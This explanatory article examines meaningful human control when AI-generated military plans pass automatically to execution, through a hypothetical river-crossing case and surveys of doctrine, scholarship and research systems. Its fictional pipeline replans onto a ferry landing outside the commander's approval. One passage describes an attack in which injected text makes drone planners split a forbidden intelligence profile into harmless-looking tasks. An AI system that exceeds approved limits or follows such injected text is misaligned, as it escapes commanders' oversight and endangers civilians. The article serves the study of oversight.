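# Meaningful human control when AI-generated military plans pass automatically to execution systems

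## What is a hierarchical planning pipeline, and where do people sit in it?

A hierarchical planning pipeline is a chain of software stages that turns a stated military aim into a plan, the plan into tasks, and the tasks into actions. One stage converts a commander's words into goals and limits that a program can work with. Another writes a plan to meet them, and another divides the plan among units. At the end, a tactical execution system carries out the tasks by moving a vehicle, assigning a weapon to a target, or changing something on a network. Reports of what happened flow back and can change the plan during the operation. The chain is hierarchical because each stage fills in details that the one before it left open.

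A handoff is the point at which one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A person may read the output and decide whether it goes further, or the data may pass through automatically. Meaningful human control roughly means enough human influence over the use of force for someone to be accountable for it. The debate over such control has mostly concerned the weapon, which is the last step, but earlier stages in a pipeline may already have determined much of what the weapon will do.

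Armed forces used hierarchical planning pipelines, with officers at every stage, long before software could do the work. The software versions copy much of that structure, so it makes sense to start with the human version.

### Levels of planning and the commander's intent

Military writers usually divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and their senior commanders decide what the force is for; Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes military strategy as a plan that connects the end goal with the ways of achieving it. At the tactical level, individual units move and fight. The operational level lies between the two and translates strategic objectives into tactical activity, according to *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, who worked on a British defence research project. They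 add that after an operation starts, the headquarters running it keeps adapting the plan over shorter timeframes. Replanning is therefore ordinary staff work that did not begin with software.

An order may pass through several headquarters, and the people who carry it out usually cannot ask the general what it was for. The commander's intent is a short statement, written for them, of the operation's purpose, the desired end state and the limits. The US Army's 2008 operations manual, which the magazine Armchair General quotes, recommends three to five sentences and includes civil considerations in the end state. An earlier manual, from 1993, required that officers two echelons down understand the intent, so a battalion commander's had to make sense to a platoon leader. Dotterer quotes the 1993 rule in *Commander's Intent*, but describes company commanders in training who put so much guidance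 in their intent statements that nobody could tell the intent from the plan. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent* treats the purpose as the enduring part of a mission, while the tasks may change as the situation develops.

In a fictional example, a brigade commander's intent is to keep enemy military supplies from crossing the river for the next 48 hours while sparing civilian traffic, so that the enemy force on the near bank cannot attack before friendly reinforcements arrive.

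The brigade's staff has to turn that sentence into orders. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, the staff receives the mission, analyses it, and then develops, analyses and compares courses of action, which are candidate plans. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. Along the way, the staff sends out warning orders so that units can start preparing. For the river, the staff might propose destroying both road bridges, or leaving them alone and striking military trucks on the road that leads to them. Destroying the bridges is simple and reliable, but it would strand civilians who need to cross. It is unclear whether "spare civilian traffic" means only that nobody should attack it, or that it should still be able to cross. In a human staff, somebody would probably ask.

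In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) place these steps inside a cycle of planning, preparation, execution and assessment, and propose a design that applies AI techniques to the planning part. They note that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature any existing system is.

### The targeting cycle

When an operation involves attacks, a second process, called targeting, runs alongside the planning. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases.

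1. The commander sets the intent, the objectives and the guidance on targets, within political limits from above.
2. Staff develop possible targets and a board validates them, checking each against the commander's intent and the law. Protected places go on a no-strike list.
3. Staff work out which lawful means could produce the desired effect on each target, and what else those means might damage.
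4. The commander approves a prioritised list, which then counts as a formal order to engage.
5. The air, land and sea commands plan the missions, issue their own orders and carry them out.
6. Staff assess whether the strikes had the desired effect and recommend whether to do more.

The sixth phase feeds the next round. NATO handles targets that appear too late for deliberate planning through a quicker procedure called dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. One of its tactical sequences is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Most of the trucks heading for the river would fall under dynamic targeting, since nobody knows in advance which trucks will come. People often call the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it a kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists parts of it that weapons can perform by themselves, including tracking a target,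 ranking several targets and timing the shot.

The US Defense Department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

### Where people can object

A person can stop an attack at many points in the six phases. Operations, intelligence and legal staff sit on the board that validates targets. Some targets are sensitive enough to need approval at NATO's strategic level or from a national government. When planners cannot remove the risk of collateral damage, they brief the commander, who may approve or cancel the engagement. An attack also needs someone with engagement authority, which is the formally delegated power to order it. A commander may pass this authority further down only where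 the rules permit.

People also have less formal chances to question or change a plan. A staff officer at the river may ask whether a civilian lorry carrying army fuel counts as military supplies. An artillery officer may refuse to fire on the approach road while cars are queuing on it. A lieutenant may see that the purpose is delay, and block the road with felled trees instead of shelling it. Most armed forces also require their members to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Each handoff in a human staff therefore passes the plan on and also gives someone new a chance to question it, reinterpret it or refuse it.

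None of this guarantees a good result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, both of which happened despite large staffs and careful procedures. Human handoffs are also slow. The US cycle for planning air missions needs 72 hours of lead time, a day longer than the whole river operation.

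### When software writes the plan

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who write for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list six functions of an AI decision-support system. It takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common body of knowledge, and connects directly to other systems. The automated steps include writing target assignments or execution orders in the right format and sending them to the units concerned. With the direct connections, nobody has to retype the information.

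Retyping an order is tedious, but it makes an officer read the order. A US Army corps used 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of that reduction was presumably in routine handling, but some of it must have been in people who could have raised a concern.

The plan's form also changes, because a plan that passes between programs has to fit into fields such as an area, a start time, a class of target and a limit on damage. "Spare civilian traffic" becomes something like a rule against attacking any vehicle that the classifier labels civilian. That is a reasonable reading, but it implicitly settles whether civilians should still be able to cross. A language model could flag the ambiguity if designed to, but the flag only helps if a person receives it and the next stage waits for the answer.

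The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, judged in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* that the seamless connection of any sensor, any decision-maker and any weapon remains more a vision than an operational reality, despite the progress visible in Ukraine and in the 2026 war with Iran. Designers can also choose not to automate planning fully. Turner and colleagues gave human planners the lead in their prototypes and required software agents to explain their outputs, reasoning that operational planning relies on tacit knowledge and judgement that are difficult to codify.

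### The river crossing as a pipeline

Suppose the brigade has a complete pipeline. The stretch of river has two road bridges and, further downstream, a small ferry that mostly carries villagers. The last column of the table marks each point where the brigade could choose to place a person.

| Stage | What the software does | Possible place for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret intent | Converts the commander's sentence into a goal, a 48-hour period, an area and a rule about civilian vehicles | The commander checks that these match what the sentence meant |
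| Write plan | Produces several courses of action and ranks them; the top one leaves the bridges standing and strikes military trucks on the approach road | The commander chooses a course of action, changes it or rejects them all |
| Assign tasks | Gives two drones patrol areas and an artillery battery a stretch of road to cover | Unit leaders and a legal adviser accept, query or refuse the tasks |
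| Execute | Moves the drones, classifies vehicles and matches weapons to trucks | An officer with engagement authority approves each attack, or watches and can stop it |
| Feedback and replanning | Compares results with the goal and revises the plan when it is failing | An officer decides whether the revised plan needs fresh approval |

The plan works for the first 19 hours, and then the trucks stop coming. A drone films soldiers carrying crates onto the ferry among the villagers, and the software registers that military supplies are crossing the river. Because the goal is no longer being met, the software starts replanning. The planning stage writes a new plan that makes the ferry landing a target area, the tasking stage redirects a drone and the battery, and the execution stage begins matching weapons to whatever it classifies as military at the landing.

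The plan the commander approved at the start did not include a ferry. The new plan serves the same purpose within the same 48 hours, so a programmer could defend treating it as only an adjustment, but a commander who saw the film would very likely want to reconsider. The pipeline will continue under the old approval unless someone has made replanning a review point, a place where work stops or can stop for a person's decision.

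### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Policy treats some parts of such a pipeline as decision-support systems and others as autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can attack without waiting for the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between these two categories because it may engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

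In the river pipeline, the stages that interpret the intent, write the plan and assign the tasks don't fire weapons, and each would count as decision support if someone bought it separately. The execution stage attacks only trucks that match the tasks it receives, so its maker could call it semi-autonomous. But if these stages are connected, and everything passes automatically once the commander has approved the plan at the start, no person picks any particular truck. A driver on the approach road is then in the same situation as with an autonomous weapon, because somebody switched on a system that chose the target and attacked it.

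One can reply that the commander did select a group, namely military trucks on this road during these 48 hours. The strength of that reply depends on how tightly an approval has to define the group. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, argued that the Pentagon's rules are unclear on this. The rules give examples such as a "particular formation of enemy tanks". The article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after spotting it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It leaves uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. The group in the river case is defined even more loosely, since some of the trucks will not have left their depot when the commander approves the plan.

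Just Security also finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and execute multi-step actions would fall in the Pentagon's categories. A House committee's draft defence bill would extend the autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

### In, on and out of the loop

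The most common shorthand for human involvement is the "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it will attack unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without anyone taking part in the decision. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

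Even for a single weapon, whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop can depend on procedure as much as on engineering. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

For a chain, the labels are nearly useless, because very different arrangements can all be truthfully described as having a human in the loop. The river pipeline has five places where a person might stand, and at each of them the brigade could put someone in the loop, on it or out of it. That makes 243 possible arrangements, 211 of which have somebody in the loop in at least one place. In one of these, a person must approve the goal, the plan, the tasks, every attack and every revision. In another, an officer confirms the wording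 of the goal at the start and nobody does anything after that.

Promises about the final decision have a similar weakness. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That promise does not cover how much the earlier stages have already fixed before a person is asked to decide, or what that person can see.

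*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows an invented strike through six stages. An analyst who cannot read the local dialect relies on a machine translation of an intercepted text message. Software then rates the likelihood that the sender belongs to the opposing army at seven out of ten. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Command quickly approves a surveillance drone based on the system's report. The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but everyone in it who approves something is in the loop by the usual definition.

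## What does meaningful human control require?

Someone can be in the loop and still control very little, so critics of autonomous weapons sought a more demanding standard. Meaningful human control became the popular one. It requires human influence to be informed, timely and effective enough to carry moral and legal responsibility. People still disagree about what that takes, and the disagreement has practical consequences for a planning pipeline, where a commander may approve a plan in the morning and take no further part while software turns it into attacks. Under some accounts of control, this could be acceptable in the right conditions, while under others it is not.

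### Article 36 and the individual attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. In 2013 the British government was promising Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would, according to the note, be "only a small technical step". The government could take that step and arguably still keep its promise, since a person would have sent the aircraft out and chosen what it searched for.

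Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It listed three requirements and left room for more.

- Information: the operator and the people planning the attack need to know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
- Action: a person has to do something positive to start the attack.
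- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

At the river crossing, approval of the plan alone clearly fails this test. Article 36 expected that someone would always set certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, but wrote that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The commander who approves strikes on the approach road can't know why the software will pick a truck that hasn't yet left its depot. The whole 48 hours doesn't seem to count as a single attack either. Article 36 allows an attack to include several target objects, but holds that control stops being meaningful when a system makes several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings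 and the likely effects. Strikes on a truck on an empty road at three in the morning and on a truck in a queue of cars at noon look like two attacks, because the surroundings and likely effects differ.

Tight limits might still provide some human control. Some ships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Their defenders argue that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long the system runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight such limits had to be. It would presumably have found an approval covering one column of trucks for the next ten minutes harder to dismiss than one lasting 48 hours.

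The phrase "meaningful human control" became a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. According to a working paper from the CNAS Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), many supporters of a ban wanted the requirement to apply to all weapons, and thought autonomous ones unlikely to meet it. As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted the change in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, and pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to weapon systems, to their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or to individual attacks. The river commander can order the drones home and the battery to cease fire, so he arguably controls the weapon systems. But he doesn't select the targets or take part in any individual attack.

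### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of what makes control meaningful on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons. Someone terrified of going outdoors may see every reason to help an injured neighbour in the street and still be unable to go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines and organisations, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

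The tracking condition requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many layers of software and devices lie between a person and the final effect, so it suits a pipeline well. The system has to register the morally relevant facts, such as whether children are present, and change its behaviour when those facts change what the people behind it have reason to do. The condition doesn't require perfection, but someone will have to set a threshold for how reliable the system must be.

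Tracking also depends on what the system would have done in different circumstances. The paper takes this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrates it with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier scored well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The river software could have the same kind of fault. Suppose the trucks keep coming and the friendly reinforcements arrive early, after 30 hours. The commander wanted to delay the supplies only to prevent an enemy attack before the reinforcements arrived, so most of the reason for killing drivers has gone. A staff officer would probably ask whether to stop. Software given only the goal of delaying supplies for 48 hours would keep attacking for another 18 hours, although its attacks during the first 30 would have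 looked entirely faithful to the commander's intent.

The tracing condition concerns the people. At least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

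The person responsible for a harm need not be at the controls when it happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving responsibly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

But the same person has to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The system is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. At the river, the engineer who wrote the replanning stage may know that it can open a new target area, while the commander believes the strikes will stay on the road.

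In *NATO's targeting process*, Roorda (2015) suggested that commanders can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control by properly following NATO's planning procedures, even if no operator is involved at the attack stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can be in control without being close to the event in space or time. But they object that procedures can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. The commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff can switch it off at once, and whether the enemy can tamper with it.

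So tracking and tracing don't rule out control by plan approval in principle. On the approach road, a well-trained commander with software that followed the purpose could satisfy both. At the ferry, however, the software fails to track the commander's concern for villagers on foot. The pipeline turned "spare civilian traffic" into a rule about vehicles, so the software may not treat those villagers as a reason to hold fire.

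Satisfying both conditions doesn't make an attack right either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy them, and is then clearly to blame. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons the software should follow. The commander, the legal adviser and the government may want different things at the river, and somebody has to decide between them.

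### Four properties for engineers

"Respond to the relevant moral reasons" is too abstract for an engineer to build from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a Delft group that included van den Hoven, derives four more concrete properties from the two conditions. The group developed them through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, so they are design proposals without experimental support. The last column applies them to a river commander who approves the plan and does nothing more.

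| Property | What it requires | River crossing with plan approval alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | An explicit statement of where the system can operate and where it ought to, with means of keeping it inside | The plan names the road and the 48 hours, but nothing keeps the replanning stage away from the ferry |
| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task, the reasons at stake and each other's limits | The commander has civilians in mind and the software has a rule about vehicles |
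| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | The commander has the authority to stop the ferry attack but doesn't know about it |
| Links between human and machine actions | People know they are responsible when they decide, and anyone can later find the decisions behind an outcome | The records lead from the ferry back to an approval that never considered it |

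Someone who merely signs off on decisions does not meet the ability requirement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has final authority over hiring but only approves the software's recommendations. The manager could reject a recommendation but hasn't engaged with any candidate enough to do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also concede that requiring the links goes beyond the original tracing condition, but they think the links are necessary if anyone is to inspect whether tracing holds.

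The table also suggests that the brigade could repair this by limiting the approval to the road and building that limit into the software, much as geofencing keeps a drone out of closed airspace. After 19 hours the pipeline would have to stop and request new approval. Approving the plan might then satisfy the four properties for the trucks, provided the commander understood the classifier and could follow events well enough to intervene. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will stay blurred. A geofence would keep shells off the ferry landing, but it wouldn't protect a funeral procession on the approach road.

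### Fail-safe, bearer of accountability and moral agent

Legal and ethical scholars have also worked backwards from what could go wrong if no person took part. They give the person three roles.

The person acts as a fail-safe by catching mistakes that would kill civilians. Machines make different mistakes from people. In adversarial tests, where researchers try to fool a system, image-recognition software has mistaken a turtle for a rifle and a school bus for an ostrich. So even a weapon that performs better than soldiers on average may make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have avoided.

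The person in control bears accountability, which ensures that a court could hold someone responsible for a war crime. A conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. The person also acts as a moral agent by making the decision to take a life, on the view that leaving this decision to a machine is an affront to the victim's dignity. Some philosophers reject that view and think a machine running its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey.

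The scholars who propose these roles would not accept plan approval at the river. They use a scale with five levels of human control:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets and a person must approve each attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set when planning or activating the mission.

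Only the top two levels would be acceptable by default. States could agree in advance on exceptions for particular weapons and settings, such as level 4 for systems that shoot down incoming shells. Plan approval falls under level 5, which the proposal excludes unless the area and time are so narrow that the human is still really choosing the target. Approving a salvo of missiles at one specific line of tanks would qualify, but approving strikes on two days of traffic on a public road would not.

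At least one air force has reached a similar conclusion. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for targets by itself inside an area that an operator had set. This didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

How strict this approach has to be depends a good deal on whether the dignity argument is sound. If it is, no improvement in the software would make level 5 acceptable for attacks on people. If it isn't, the case against plan approval rests on errors and accountability, and would weaken as software got better at telling villagers from soldiers.

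### Control across an organisation

All of this gives a lot of weight to the person nearest the weapon, who may know very little even in an ordinary strike by a crewed aircraft. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives the target's description and coordinates, a collateral damage estimate and a recommended weapon. Staff and legal advisers have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer indicates the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. A satellite-guided bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

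That is uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a computer says so. Ekelhof concludes that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Control is distributed across the people who set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate damage and choose weapons, so the question should be whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on observation of exercises. It is good evidence that discretion doesn't rest with the person who fires the weapon, but it doesn't show that the existing distribution of control is good enough.

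The river commander approves the plan, which on this account is one of the ways people normally exercise control. But the F-16 pilot could act on so little knowledge because other people had examined that particular compound. In the automated pipeline, nobody has examined any particular truck, and nobody has looked at the ferry landing at all. If software does the staff's work, one person's approval of the plan is most of what remains of the distributed control.

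A two-tiered account of meaningful human control includes the weapon's designers as well as military planners. Its operational tier is the military planning that Ekelhof describes, which limits what any soldier or weapon may do in a mission. Its design tier uses tracking and tracing so that the weapon responds to the intentions of the people who plan with it. The tiers depend on each other because planners can't choose a weapon sensibly without understanding how it behaves, and engineers can't make it responsive without knowing what planners will need it to do. On this account, even a weapon that selects its own targets can be under meaningful human control when both tiers are in order.

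This is probably the account most favorable to plan approval. The attack on the trucks could meet its standard if the brigade's planners had helped design the pipeline and had cleared the road as a target area. An acknowledged weakness is that a weapon adapting to a changing scene, especially on the ground, may go beyond what the planners decided in advance, as with the switch to the ferry.

Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, looks for human control throughout a weapon's life, from design and development through operational planning to tactical planning and engagement. In her imagined example, a drone requests permission to hit a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the time runs out, and the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks that focusing only on the operator overlooks the developers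 who set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

She also criticizes Article 36's list. She argues that the laws of war already require commanders to gather information before an attack, that requiring a positive action for every attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy worth having, and that accountability applies afterwards and doesn't affect how the system performs. This last criticism seems too quick. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven value tracing largely because people who know they will answer for a system have a reason to prevent harm beforehand. A commander who expects to answer for everything the replanning stage does is more likely to ask what it can do.

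Trabucco doesn't say how much control at each stage is enough, and she denies that the stages simply add up to meaningful control. Her account therefore doesn't settle whether human control over the river crossing was meaningful. But it does draw attention to whoever decided, probably months before the operation and far from the river, that the replanning stage could add target areas.

### The wording states prefer

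Not all governments use Article 36's phrase. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British government said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed this as recognition that there is a limit, but complained in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* that the position lacked detail.

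Ekelhof compared several such formulas and found that the specifications behind them were largely similar, with most of the dispute at the margins. Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, later wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that even its earliest version did not mean physical control over a weapon. She understands human control broadly, as the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war, which also narrows the differences between the formulas.

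The differences between "judgment", "control" and "involvement" matter when plans pass automatically to execution systems. A commander who reads the plan, weighs it and approves it has exercised judgment and has certainly been involved. It is much more doubtful that the same commander controls what happens 19 hours later. Judgment can be complete at the moment of approval, whereas control suggests a power to affect events for as long as they last. "Involvement" is the weakest of the three terms, since almost any contribution would count.

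"Meaningful" suggests a minimum standard that outsiders could hold a state to, while "appropriate" leaves each armed force to decide what suits its own operations. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, concluded that practice with such weapons has already made a reduced role for operators seem acceptable and "appropriate". Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* similarly warned that states might interpret "appropriate care", another proposed term, too loosely. But a flexible term can cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city without implying that they need the same supervision. The legal force of any of these phrases depends on the documents that contain them.

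### Is the concept too vague to apply?

Ekelhof wrote of meaningful human control in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Diplomacy since then has done little to clarify it. The ICRC still uses the term in its demands, most recently in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November. That same week, parties to the UN convention that covers such weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). If everyone can endorse the standard while building different systems, it may do very little to constrain what they build.

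Defenders reply that the openness is deliberate. In a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes explained that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further collective definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise expect its content to vary with the setting, because a car and a weapon should respond to different reasons. The law of war already relies on such open standards. Commanders apply the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, even though, as Article 36 noted, nobody can say exactly where the tipping point lies.

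The comparison is limited because the rule on excessive harm is binding law with a body of interpretation behind it, while someone still has to define meaningful human control for each kind of system. For the river pipeline, a rule might allow software to strike identified military trucks on the approach road while an officer watches, and require a new approval for any new target area. A government could accept the concept and reject that rule, so some of the disagreement shifts from the concept to the specific rules.

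Still, the river example suggests that the concept has content, because accounts built on quite different foundations partly agree on how it applies. None of them gives clear grounds for defending the attack on the ferry. They disagree about the trucks, where plan approval fails Article 36's test and the five-level scale but could satisfy the tracking-and-tracing and two-tiered accounts under demanding conditions.

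### If everyone contributes, who decides?

Another worry about distributed control is that it can let everyone involved deny having made the decision. In the attack on the ferry landing, an engineer wrote the replanning stage, a staff officer drew the map, the commander approved the plan and a lieutenant was watching the drone's video. Each contributed to the attack, and each can honestly say that someone else decided. Trabucco calls this the many hands problem. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that the capacity to decide and act emerges from the interaction of people and machines, so looking at either separately can't explain it. If so, software makes the problem worse, and an organisation might be described as in control when no one was.

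An organisation can share the work among many people and still assign the decision to a particular person, as armies routinely do. Dozens of people may prepare a strike, but under NATO's procedure a commander approves the target list, and someone holds engagement authority for the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that whether a person is in control depends partly on their position in a recognised system of duties, and their tracing condition requires at least one individual with both the understanding and the responsibility. Ekelhof thinks meaningful human control could still serve as the threshold for what is acceptable, provided that people apply it to the whole targeting process.

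In a human staff, though, every decision is made by someone who knows they are making it, whereas the replanning stage can replace the road with the ferry landing without anyone knowing. For the reply to hold in a pipeline, the brigade has to assign such decisions to a named person in advance and make the software wait for that person to decide.

Some of this work falls to the commander before the operation starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance, which may prevent them from doing what they should. In their view, pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the system leaves them able to act rightly, and its designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. The commander at the river should likewise ask, before approving anything, what the software can change without further permission. If nobody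 on the staff can answer, the commander isn't yet in a position to approve the plan.

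## How does software turn a commander's intent into executed actions?

The way builders connect the stages determines what the software can change without further permission. Armed forces publish little about these connections, so the clearest designs to study are research systems, most of which have run only in simulators. Some pass a finished plan directly to whatever carries it out, while others stop and return the plan to a person.

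Turning an order into commands for a program can lose a limit that was clear in the original. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes reconnaissance drones whose plain-English order forbids them to enter a certain zone or to assemble a complete intelligence profile of one facility without command approval. A language model on each drone converts the order into short commands in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and a conventional controller executes them. One such command has fields for the action, the drone, the sector and the sensor. None of these fields can express the ban on assembling the profile. In the paper's attack scenario, text that the planner picks up during the mission tells it to split the collection into separate tasks, which gather the facility's coordinates, imagery, communications and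 access route. Each task looks harmless, but together they produce the profile that the commander prohibited.

### IFPV, from intent to simulated attack

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a longer chain, built at Zhengzhou University in China. Their scenario is an air attack in which bombers have to destroy a command centre behind layered air defences, while fighters escort them and keep the defenders busy. The commander's intent enters as text, together with a structured list of every unit's position, condition, ammunition and weapons. Four stages then produce the plan:

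1. Pathfinder proposes several routes that fit the intent and avoid known threats.
2. Analyst runs a quick forward simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the likely losses and the time needed.
3. Planner uses the routes and estimates to write a timed sequence of actions for all the aircraft, including movements, weapon launches and escort.
4. Validator, an ordinary rule-based program, checks the sequence against hard constraints. If it finds a violation, it returns the details to Planner, which repairs the plan and submits it again.

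The constraints are physical and practical, such as weapon range, ammunition and timing. Validator can catch a bomber launching a missile it doesn't have, but it could check a rule about sparing civilians only if someone wrote the rule in a form it could use. The commander's intent itself may also not reach the later stages. In the paper's equations, it is an input only to Pathfinder, and the later stages work from routes, estimates and constraints, although the actual prompts may repeat it.

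A plan that passes goes into a simulator, where the attacking side executes it strictly and can't change it on the way. The defending side does adapt. It uses a language model that the team trained on records from the simulator to predict where the aircraft will go next, with extra weight on the bombers, and it redirects its defences accordingly. The simulator runs the attack many times with random variation and gives the plan a score:

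plan quality = (λ₁ × success rate) − (λ₂ × cost) − (λ₃ × deviation from the planned paths)

The cost term combines losses and ammunition. The three λ weights determine how many aircraft a better chance of success is worth, a judgement a commander would normally expect to make.

The plan goes to simulated execution without a human step in between. The commander supplies the intent at the start and can use the scores at the end to choose among plans. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to let people refine a plan along the way. This design is sensible for a simulator, which is meant to run each plan many times without risk. But the output is already a timed list of weapon launches that a machine can carry out without interpreting anything, so the system remains a planning aid only because that list goes to a simulator.

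The headline results compare performance with that of a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. Mission success rose from 72% of runs to 86%, a relative improvement of 19.4%. "Operational cost", which means platform attrition and is apparently the average number of aircraft lost per run, fell from 2.28 to 1.33, a relative cut of 41.7%. The comparison used a simpler opponent, called No_Brain, instead of the adaptive one.

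IFPV kept its advantage in success rate against the adaptive opponent, which was a stronger enemy. Its plans succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49.33% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. But IFPV lost slightly more aircraft, with 0.84 per run compared with Gemini's 0.75.

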